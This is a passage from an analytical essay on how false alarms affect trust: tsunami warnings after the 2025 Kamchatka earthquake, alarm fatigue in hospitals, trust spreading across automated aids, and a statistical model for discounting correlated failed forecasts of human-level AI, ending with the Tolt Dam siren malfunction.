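The July 2025 earthquake off Kamchatka set off alerts around the Pacific. In Japan, evacuation orders covered more than 1.9 million people, according to Kim (2025), in *Tsunami Warning Across Japan... Kamchatka 8.7 Earthquake, 1.9 Million Evacuated 'High Alert'*. The headline wrongly describes them all as evacuated. The Irish Examiner's *In Japan, tsunami warning resurfaces memories of Fukushima disaster* (2025) described residents rushing to higher ground, but later surveys found that most people had stayed where they were. The highest wave the Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) recorded was 1.4 metres, at the port of Kuji.

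Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, surveyed 1,155 adults who had been within 4 km of the coast in the warned areas. During the initial, milder advisory, 23% left. During the tsunami warning that followed, 17% went to a shelter or elsewhere, 41% deliberately stayed put and 41% took no action. The lower share leaving during the warning may only mean that the most worried people had already gone.

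Many of those who did nothing explained that it "would probably be fine this time". Ohtomo and Kimura interpret this as optimism, but it could also reflect the cry-wolf effect. Only 36% of the respondents expected a tsunami disaster within 30 years, compared with 88% for an earthquake, so many may never have felt in much danger.

Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, found a similar response in Shingu, a city 2,800 km from the earthquake, where nobody had felt strong shaking. Of 283 respondents, 18% evacuated, including 31% of those who believed they were inside the flood zone and 11% of those who believed they were outside it. The most common reason for staying was that the person's location seemed safe (54%), followed by work (24%). For many respondents, that judgement was reasonable, since the hazard map is based on a 14-metre wave and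 the actual one was about half a metre. But staying was risky for anyone on low ground, because nobody knew the wave's height beforehand.

Responses varied along the coast. *Resident Evacuation and Municipal Response Following the Issuance of a Tsunami Warning* (Kawamura, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents of the northern city of Kushiro fled far beyond the zones that the warning covered, and that the city needed more evacuation centres than it had planned. Miyagi Prefecture, one of the worst hit in 2011, received 4,183 answers to a survey through a mobile app. Its *津波避難行動と防災意識に関するアンケート調査結果* (2025) shows that 78% had thought a tsunami would really come when they heard the warning, though only 26% had thought so strongly. A history of harmless alarms had plainly not destroyed belief there, although app users are probably more alert to disasters than their neighbours, and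 Miyagi's history sets it apart from Shingu.

In Hawaii, the dispute was over whether the alarm had been false. The highest wave there was 1.7 metres (5.7 feet), at Kahului on Maui, and The Watchers (2025) reported no major damage or casualties. That evening the Hawaii Tourism Authority told visitors in *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) that the waves had been smaller than the models predicted, but the highest wave was within the forecast range of 3 to 10 feet.

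Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, blames how officials communicated the danger. The forecast of 3 to 10 feet was for exposed harbours facing north and north-west, but the call for "urgent action" went out to the whole state. Businger thinks overstating the threat may lead some people to ignore the next warning. Wiens, an editor at the news site Honolulu Civil Beat, argues that such alerts are not false alarms, because experts are reporting a real danger that may fall short of the worst case. Wiens also expects the mild waves to embolden sceptics. Wiens is right by the forecasters' standard, but a family that spent the evening in traffic and came home to a dry street will probably count the warning as a false alarm.

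Traffic may discourage people from evacuating again more than the label "false alarm" does. Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i County escapes a disaster, but lessons can be learned* (2025) reports that roads on Hawaii Island jammed for hours, though most drivers had left the flood zones before the first waves. On Oahu, 92% of the traffic in the jam was unnecessary, according to initial findings from a state study reported by News From The States (2026). Many people had fled from places that were already safe. SAN's *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* reports that Hilo residents told local officials they feared being trapped in a future disaster. If Hawaii residents react as people did in Port Alberni, the drivers who had the worst journeys will be the least willing to leave again.

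That remains a guess. The Japanese surveys took place within four months of the alarm and recorded what people had done in July. Nobody seems to have checked how the same residents, in Japan or Hawaii, responded to a later warning.

### When the warning system changes

Tsunami warnings have changed a great deal since 1960, with better instruments, offshore buoys and new procedures. An old system's false alarms may be a poor guide to its replacement's reliability, so the public could in principle disregard them when judging new warnings. Do people do that, or do they trust the new system less because of the old one's record?

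No study of the tsunamis above compared people's trust in warnings before and after a change in the warning system. The closest case is Hilo's siren code, where many residents applied the old rule to the new signal. This is evidence of habit, but it doesn't show whether they also carried over their distrust. The sirens sounded the same, and people can't judge a new system separately from the old one unless they know it is new.

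Hilo's later history looks more encouraging. After 1960 the authorities revised the warning system and sent schoolchildren home with instructions for their parents. In February 2010, when a Chilean earthquake again sent a tsunami towards Hawaii, the streets of downtown Hilo were empty within hours of the first sirens, according to Schmidt. Emergency workers had also knocked on doors. The waves were smaller than expected, but officials evacuated low-lying parts of the town again in March 2011. Schmidt doesn't say how many people left each time, so the second evacuation doesn't prove that people trusted the warnings as much as before.

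The contrast between 1960 and 2010 also does not show that people judged the new system on its merits. Fifty years had passed, and the town had learned what could happen when people ignored a siren. A proper test would survey the same people before and after a change of system, along with people in a similar town that kept its old one. How much the old false alarms should lower people's trust in the new system depends on how much of the old system's error the new one shares. Buoy readings can help forecasters rule out a large wave sooner. But people near the earthquake have to leave before anyone can read the buoys, so much of the old false alarm record still applies to them.

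## Hospital alarms

A hospital monitor can sound more than a hundred times a day, while a coastal town may hear its tsunami sirens a few times in ten years. Researchers can therefore film nurses for an afternoon and measure whether a run of alarms that need no action delays the response to the next one. Clinicians use the term "alarm fatigue" for slower or missing responses after many such alarms.

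### What sets off a monitor

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm through electrodes on the skin, along with breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Its alarm sounds when a reading stays outside preset limits for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor fails or comes loose.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every monitor alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false.

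| Alarm | What should set it off | Alarms checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart quivers instead of pumping | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least six fast beats that start in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least six such beats at a moderate pace | 4,361 | 95% |
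| Ventricular bradycardia | At least three such beats at a slow pace | 1,260 | 97% |

Ordinary movement explains some of the false alarms. The electrodes give seven views of the heartbeat, and when a patient brushes their teeth, six of them can look like a lethal rhythm while the seventh shows a normal one. The bedside screens displayed only two of the seven views. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the views, produced 45% of the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

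Many true alarms needed no action either. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 cases of ventricular tachycardia, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack automatically. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

Alarm counts vary widely between hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, with 771 in one unit. Outside intensive care, a hospitalized child can generate up to 152 alarms a day, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019). In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from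 under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and was 1% on the one children's ward in the review.

### Deaths linked to alarms

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. A separate government database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Hospitals mostly report to the Joint Commission voluntarily, so its figures can't show how common such deaths are or whether they are rising.

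The alert calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. It does count 36 cases in which staff had wrongly turned the alarm off, 30 with no adequate alarm system, 25 in which the alarm couldn't be heard everywhere, and 21 with the wrong settings. Staff may switch alarms off because they are tired of false ones, but a missing or inaudible alarm is no evidence of fatigue.

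Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 in which low heart rate alarms sounded several times before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. If their memories were right, the nurses had stopped noticing the alarms and never judged them to be false, so their failure to respond had little to do with credence.

### Nurses on film

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Reviewers then decided whether each alarm led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. This was true of 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the general ward, though 76% of the intensive care alarms correctly indicated the patient's condition.

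The researchers timed responses to potentially serious alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared each response time with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that came from the same patient and had needed no action. The modelled times come from a statistical curve they fitted to the data.

| Setting | Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
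|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

As useless alarms accumulated, modelled response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In the raw ward figures, the typical response was no slower after 80 or more useless alarms than after a few, but the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. This pattern is more dangerous because an average can hide the long delays.

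The study was too small to separate fatigue from other causes. Only 27 of the intensive care alarms were in the highest group. A patient whose monitor sounds constantly may also be sicker, or may share a nurse with another demanding patient. The nurses also knew the cameras were there, and four said they had come faster because of them.

A larger follow-up by the same team weakens the case for fatigue. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and that exposure to useless alarms in the previous two hours had no clear effect on response time. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for the alarms that needed action. Nurses responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms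 and a little more slowly with each hour of their shift. Those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues.

The team took this as a sign that nurses are good at predicting which alarms matter. Fifty alarms is a small sample, and if the follow-up used the earlier definition, some alarms counted as needing action because a nurse had come and acted. But other research also finds that nurses choose which alarms to answer. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found that nurses in a neonatal unit answered only a fraction of critical alarms, and that the type of alarm, how long it lasted and the infant's condition influenced which ones they answered.

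Some delay is reasonable. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, a nurse in the 2015 study would have spent about a quarter of an hour finding one alarm that needed action in intensive care, and more than three hours on the ward, time taken from other patients. A ward nurse is right to give the next alarm a 1% chance of mattering, unless it differs from the others.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study of alarm exposure and response time, and its results suggest that workload slows responses. On an adult ward, nurses took about 58 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach the quarter with the fewest, but the number of *false* alarms had no link with response time.

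### Repeated reminders to doctors

Computers also interrupt doctors with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines or tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

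Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians tire of a reminder because they have seen it too often or because they receive too many uninformative ones at once, and the evidence favoured the second explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (reminders the same clinician had already seen that year for the same patient) went with a further 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline in the months after their launch.

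These comparisons are between clinicians, who may differ in other ways. A doctor who has already considered a reminder and decided against it also has good reason to dismiss the repeat. Familiarity probably matters for some alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

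The newest research relies mostly on staff reports. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also from 2026, found 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored the alerts or switched them off. In a 2026 interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had never relied on them, so a survey asking only about fatigue would make those alerts look successful.

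### What laboratory experiments explain

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of experiments on false alarms. Volunteers received staged warnings, called A, B and C, that an electric shock was coming. After Breznitz cancelled a threat, they were less afraid when he announced the next one.

In one design, people had three minutes in which they could act to protect themselves. Breznitz found that most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. If false alarms dull that first reaction, they do so at the point when most protective action occurs.

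The volunteers had good reason to lower their credence, because they had thought an announced shock was almost certain to come. A nurse knows from training that heart alarms are less reliable than that, so a single false one should lower credence much less.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, in later experiments, studied how people respond to alarms of varying reliability. People tend to answer roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. If they think 30% of alarms are true, they answer about 30%.

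Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 alarms are true, each check costs 1, and ignoring a true alarm costs 20. Checking every alarm costs 100 and ignoring every alarm costs 200. Someone who matches probabilities by checking ten at random will find one true alarm on average and miss nine, for a total cost of 190. Under the cost–loss rule, this person should check every alarm, because the 10% chance that an alarm is true is above the 5% break-even point. The Philadelphia nurses could apparently pick out the alarms that were likely to be true, and a nurse who can do that does far better than chance.

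Frequent false alarms make people slower to respond when a monitor sounds, whereas missed emergencies make them stop trusting its silence, so they keep checking the patient themselves. Researchers use "compliance" for responding to an alarm and "reliance" for trusting its silence. In the seasonal forecast experiment, people who had experienced many misses similarly paid for protection even without a warning.

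### Why the effect is stronger than for hurricanes

At the San Francisco rate, a nurse with two patients hears about 190 alarms in a 12-hour shift, enough to learn how often each patient's alarms are false. The Horry County residents faced six hurricanes in just over three years, too few to tell whether a forecaster was poor or just unlucky.

Nurses also get feedback faster than hurricane evacuees do. A nurse who enters the room can usually see at once whether the patient is in trouble, and this happens many times a day. Evacuees may wait days to learn whether they needed to leave, and by the next season they remember the storm's strength and track as well as the outcome.

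Responding to an alarm also takes nurses away from other work. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, estimates that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working day reacting to alarms. A family deciding whether to leave the coast can put other tasks aside to protect itself, while a nurse has to weigh one patient's needs against another's.

Part of the difference may come from measurement, since cameras can capture a delay of a few minutes, while hurricane surveys mostly record whether people left.

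### Which remedies changed response

Most hospital remedies aim to reduce the number of alarms. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of these remedies. Most of the studies changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change worked.

| Remedy | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | More episodes of truly low oxygen |
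| Waiting 15 seconds before sounding (calculated from the same trial) | Similar reduction | Would have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops |
| Wider limits and delays, with every patient on a monitor | About four per patient per day afterwards | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |
| Giving some alarms a lower priority (two studies) | Fewer in both | No more adverse events in the one study that checked |
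| A manual on managing alarms for intensive care nurses | Not the main aim | Effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% |

The first four rows show that hospitals can cut the number of alarms, sometimes without apparent harm, but they don't show that nurses came sooner to the remaining alarms. The manual is the only remedy in the table with a measured change in response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor. The gain was modest, and more than half of the alarms still got an ineffective response, such as silencing the alarm without investigating. A before-and-after comparison of nurses also can't rule out other causes.

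Setting alarm limits for each patient might reduce unnecessary alarms. One San Francisco patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because the heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular rhythm alarm into a silent message. Longer delays could also reduce alarms for signs of poor blood flow to the heart, since 91% of these in the cardiac unit lasted a minute or less, too short to meet the usual definition of the condition. These are estimates of what would have happened, and the researchers did not test whether nurses would then have responded faster.

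The share of alerts that doctors accept can also rise without any change in their behavior. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts after their hospital removed irrelevant ones. If doctors accept 10 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that nobody ever accepted, the acceptance rate doubles to 20%. To show that the doctors had regained attention or trust, researchers would need to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the removal.

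### One faulty aid among several

The Joint Commission lists similar-sounding alarms among the problems with hospital devices. When several devices share a room, an unreliable one may make staff doubt the others. Psychologists have studied this with simulated aircraft gauges, each paired with an automatic aid that indicates whether the gauge shows a fault.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Keller and Rice (2010) in which people monitored two gauges while flying a simulated drone. They had automated aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, which they were free to follow or ignore. When one aid was unreliable, people also trusted the reliable one less. The researchers call this system-wide trust, because people judge the aids as a group, as opposed to component-specific trust, in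 which they judge each aid by its own record.

The first experiment had a small sample from one university, and the bad aid made up half the system. Later experiments reduced its share. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges with one imperfect aid and still found the effect, this time with misses instead of false alarms. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges and a larger sample. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never failed, but people still lost trust in those seven. The aids' average reliability was above 96%, so a person who pooled their records would have had little reason to doubt any of them.

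In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), which also used eight gauges, false alarms spread more mistrust to the perfect aids than misses did. This affected both how much people followed those aids' warnings and how much they trusted their silence. So when there are several aids, false alarms damage more than compliance with warnings.

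In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave some people information and feedback about four aids. This improved their overall performance, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit. People in these experiments therefore discounted sources that had never failed, even when they had information that could have corrected the mistake.

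Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. Compared with people who read about a trip without a failure, these participants had less trust in both the failed device and unrelated ones, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes. People who felt most negative about failing automation lost the most trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, income and familiarity with automated devices did not predict the loss of trust.

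These findings come from simulated gauges and imagined journeys, and Rice and colleagues say trained operators such as pilots might react differently. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez et al. (2022) still consider it unresolved whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails will also stop trusting the car's other aids.

Hospital staff give some reason to expect experts to distinguish between types of alarm. A nurse who lumped together all the San Francisco rhythm alarms would give each about an 11% chance of being true, although 68% of the ventricular fibrillation alarms were true. The Philadelphia nurses came fastest for lethal rhythms, so they evidently didn't treat every alarm alike. Airline passengers lack that experience, and it may be reasonable for them to let some mistrust spread from one system to another,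 since the same company probably maintains both the oxygen masks and the landing gear.

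## Whether one forecaster's failure counts against another

One forecaster's failed date is evidence against another's only if whatever misled the first is likely to have misled the second. Similarly, doubts about an aircraft's oxygen masks can reasonably extend to its landing gear if the same company maintains both. Statisticians have a model for calculating how much one forecaster's failure should count against another, but the listener has to supply its most important number.

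### Shared bias and own error

In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris argued that a listener should treat an expert's statement as data. The listener estimates how likely this expert would be to say "five years" if the true wait were five, fifteen or fifty years, and then applies Bayes' rule. If the expert's dates usually come too early, "five years" may be good evidence for a wait of fifteen, just as a thermometer known to read two degrees high is as useful as an accurate one.

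With several experts, the listener also needs to know how their errors go together. In 1981 Robert Winkler developed a method for this in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, and found that the combined estimate depends heavily on how closely the sources are related. The simplest version of the idea splits each forecaster's error in two:

**error = shared bias + own error**

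The shared bias is the same for everyone in the group, while each forecaster's own error is unrelated to the others'. Two forecasters who rely on the same low estimate of the brain's computing power share a bias. If one of them also makes an arithmetic mistake, that mistake is part of that forecaster's own error.

The correlation between two forecasters' errors, ρ (rho), is then the variance of the shared part divided by the total variance, as *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) derives. When the shared and individual parts have equal variance, ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0, one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and when ρ is 1, all forecasters make the same error.

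In the Bovens and Hartmann model described earlier, an unreliable source answers at random, so its mistakes are independent of other sources' mistakes. Claveau (2013) objects to this in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and models unreliable sources as systematically biased. Claveau's model suits forecasts better, since almost all of the well-known early AI forecasters named dates that were too soon.

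### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Averaging the forecasts of *n* people shrinks their own errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't touch the bias they share. Suppose one forecast has an error variance of 1, of which ρ is shared and 1 − ρ is the forecaster's own. The average of *n* such forecasts has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent forecasts has a variance of 1/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the group:

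**effective number of forecasters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)**

Survey statisticians use the same formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. A pollster learns less about a country from a hundred interviews in one village than from a hundred spread across the country, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

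Under the formula, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent forecasters. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation ρ of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits remarkably low, and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found it surprising how little one more correlated expert usually adds.

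The next table applies the formula to five forecasters and to 65, the number of individual AI forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined. The last column gives the share of the five forecasters' average error that a listener should expect in a sixth group member's forecast. This share equals ρ times the effective number for five forecasters.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 5 forecasters are worth | 65 forecasters are worth | Ceiling for any number | Share of the five's average error to expect in a sixth |
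|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 65 | None | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 95% |

Correlation therefore has two opposite effects on an argument from past failures. It makes the failures fewer than they look, and it makes each of them more relevant to the next forecast. Dozens of independent failures have no bearing on the latest forecaster. A sceptic has a stronger argument if the failures share a cause with the new forecast, even though they then amount to only a few separate failures.

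The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measured value for AI dates, and measured values elsewhere vary widely. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) reports that the errors of professional forecasters in a long-running American survey correlate at 0.80–0.84 for economic growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation. The survey's roughly 40 participants are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula gives the right answer for a typical group even when some pairs of forecasters are more correlated than others, if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance.

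AI forecasters' errors are about as strongly correlated as the economists'. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions that had already been settled. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after dropping the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one cause and notes that earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds.

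Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if the group is not biased, because surprises affect everyone together. An unforeseeable recession, for example, will make every economist's growth forecast too high that quarter, but the next quarter's forecasts may be fine. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting* treats the shared part of the error as entirely due to the unpredictability of the outcome. Diebold and colleagues allow for both bias and surprise by assuming that some fraction of the shared error carries over from one period to the next, while the rest is new. If that fraction is zero, a shared failure last year is no evidence against this year's forecasts.

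The early forecasters of human-level AI shared the mistake of underestimating how hard the problem was. Everybody now knows that it has taken more than twenty years, so present forecasters no longer make part of that mistake. They may still underestimate the difficulty that remains.

### Correcting a new date

When adjusting a forecast date for other forecasters' errors, it helps to measure those errors in doublings of the waiting time. An event that takes twice as long as forecast gives an error of +1, one that takes four times as long gives +2, and one that takes half as long gives −1. Simon allowed ten years for a computer chess champion and it took forty, an error of +2.

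Suppose, for illustration, that the shared and own parts of the error both have a variance of 1 and that, before seeing any results, the listener thinks the shared bias as likely to be early as late. Four forecasters' events then take four times as long as they said, on average, so the average error is +2. The listener should not put all of this down to shared bias, since the own errors of four people could have gone the same way by luck. The best estimate is:

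**estimated shared bias = average error × *n* / (*n* + own variance / shared variance)**

With four forecasters this is 2 × 4/5, or 1.6 doublings.

Suppose a fifth person gives a 50% chance that the event happens within 5 years. If this person has the same bias as the others, the listener should lengthen the estimate by 1.6 doublings, or a factor of about three, to 15 years. If the new forecaster's bias has a correlation of 0.25 with the others' bias, only a quarter of the 1.6 doublings applies, and the estimate becomes 6.6 years. If the biases are unrelated, the estimate stays at 5 years.

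| Evidence and relation to the new forecaster | Corrected date | Chance that the event comes within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures, unrelated bias | 5 years | 50% |
| Four failures, biases correlate at 0.25 | 6.6 years | 39% |
| Four failures, same bias | 15 years | 7% |
| Forty failures, same bias | 19 years | 3% |

Multiplying the number of failures by ten, with the same average error, moves the date only from 15 years away to 19. No number of failures can move it past 20 years, four times the stated wait, because the earlier waits were on average four times as long as forecast. Judging that the new forecaster doesn't share the earlier bias moves the date from 15 years away to 5. People who argue about old AI dates put a lot of effort into counting them, but by this model they should mostly argue about how closely the new forecaster is connected to the old ones.

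The corrected date is also very uncertain. Even if all five forecasters share the same bias and the first four have failed, the fifth has an individual error that nobody has observed. The model gives about a two-in-three chance that the event comes between 7 and 32 years from now. A record of premature forecasts therefore justifies a later central date but doesn't rule out an early arrival. The 7% chance of the event within five years may matter a great deal if the event is a disaster.

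### What the correction leaves out

The example assumed that all four events eventually happened, but many failed forecasts are about events that still haven't. For those forecasts, we can calculate only a minimum error. In 1960, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-six years later they still cannot do all of it, so the error is at least 1.7 doublings.

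Treating the minimum error as the final error makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose a forecaster said ten years, and twenty have passed without the event. The error so far is 1 doubling. Under the assumptions of the example, the listener should expect a final error of about 1.8 doublings, which would put the event about 36 years after the forecast. The difference matters most for recent forecasts. A five-year forecast from the end of 2020 can have an error of only about a quarter of a doubling by the end of 2026, however wrong it eventually proves to be.

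The choice of forecasts can bias the estimate in the other direction. Most lists of failed dates leave out forecasts that were too cautious. If four forecasters whose events came in half the expected time were added to the four with an average error of +2, the average would fall to +0.5. The corrected time for the new forecaster's event would then be 6.8 years instead of 15.

A listener can also correct for the same error twice. A forecaster who has read the history of AI forecasts may have thought of ten years, remembered how often such dates slipped, and announced twenty. A listener who then lengthens the twenty years because of that history counts the old failures a second time. The only way to tell whether the forecaster has already adjusted is to learn how they arrived at the number.

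The date also depends on the assumed variances. If biases shared by a whole group are usually smaller than the example assumes, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the same four failures give a date of 10 years. A listener who has seen only one group fail can't tell from that how much groups usually vary, and has to use judgment.

Nobody can calculate the correlation between the old forecasters and the new one before the new date has come due, either. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested several ways of asking people for a correlation. Experience with the subject and training both helped somewhat, and averaging the answers from different methods could also help. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging the judgements of several people also improved accuracy, though each extra person or method added less.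 For AI dates, a listener could guess the correlation directly, estimate it again from how many of the old forecasters' mistakes the new one could still be making, and average the two estimates. The result will still be rough, but the table shows that even telling "unrelated" from "the same" is worthwhile.

### What makes forecasters wrong together

The most obvious reason forecasters fail together is that they share information, and *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions depend on each other for this reason alone. If ten people base their dates on one published trend, an error in the trend makes all ten wrong, even if they have never met and believe that they confirm one another. Forecasters who share a method can also fail together, even when their data differ. Moravec and Waltz each compared the growth of computing power with the needs of the brain, so both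 their dates fail if AI needs more than computing power.

Forecasters who use different data and methods can still share a bias if they have the same incentives. The heads of AI companies compete with each other, but all of them need investors, and an early date makes an investment look more attractive. Academics who are tired of hype may have the opposite incentive. People in one social circle also hear the same arguments and know which dates their friends would find ridiculous. Three clusters make up most of Muehlhauser's collection, which is a reason to suspect this kind of influence, though friends can also disagree.

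Forecasters may also agree on the wrong goal, as many of the first AI researchers did when they treated chess as a test of human-level AI. Several people could have made good, independent forecasts of chess programs and still all have been wrong about human-level AI, because they shared a mistaken definition of it.

Similarities between two forecasters matter only if they caused the earlier failure. Two forecasters may have attended the same university and failed for unrelated reasons. A useful test is to apply the new forecaster's reasoning to what was known at the time of the old failure. If it would have produced much the same date, the old failure counts heavily against it. If it would have produced a much later date, the new forecaster has probably avoided at least that mistake.

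### The sirens below Tolt Dam

Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State, is 14 miles downriver from Tolt Dam, part of Seattle's water supply. Instruments track the level of the reservoir, the river's flow at two places below the dam, and electrical loops that would break if the top of the dam gave way. According to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Warning System False Alarm on July 28, 2020* (2020), two of these four measurements had to indicate a problem before a 20-minute countdown to the sirens began, which gave staff time to check the dam on camera.

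On 28 July 2020 the sirens broadcast an order to evacuate the town, without any countdown. Metal shavings from a hole drilled in a panel during maintenance had probably short-circuited a backup controller. Staff confirmed within about a minute that the alarm was false, but the sirens did not respond to their commands and sounded for 38 minutes. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) describes blocked roads and people abandoning their cars to flee on foot.

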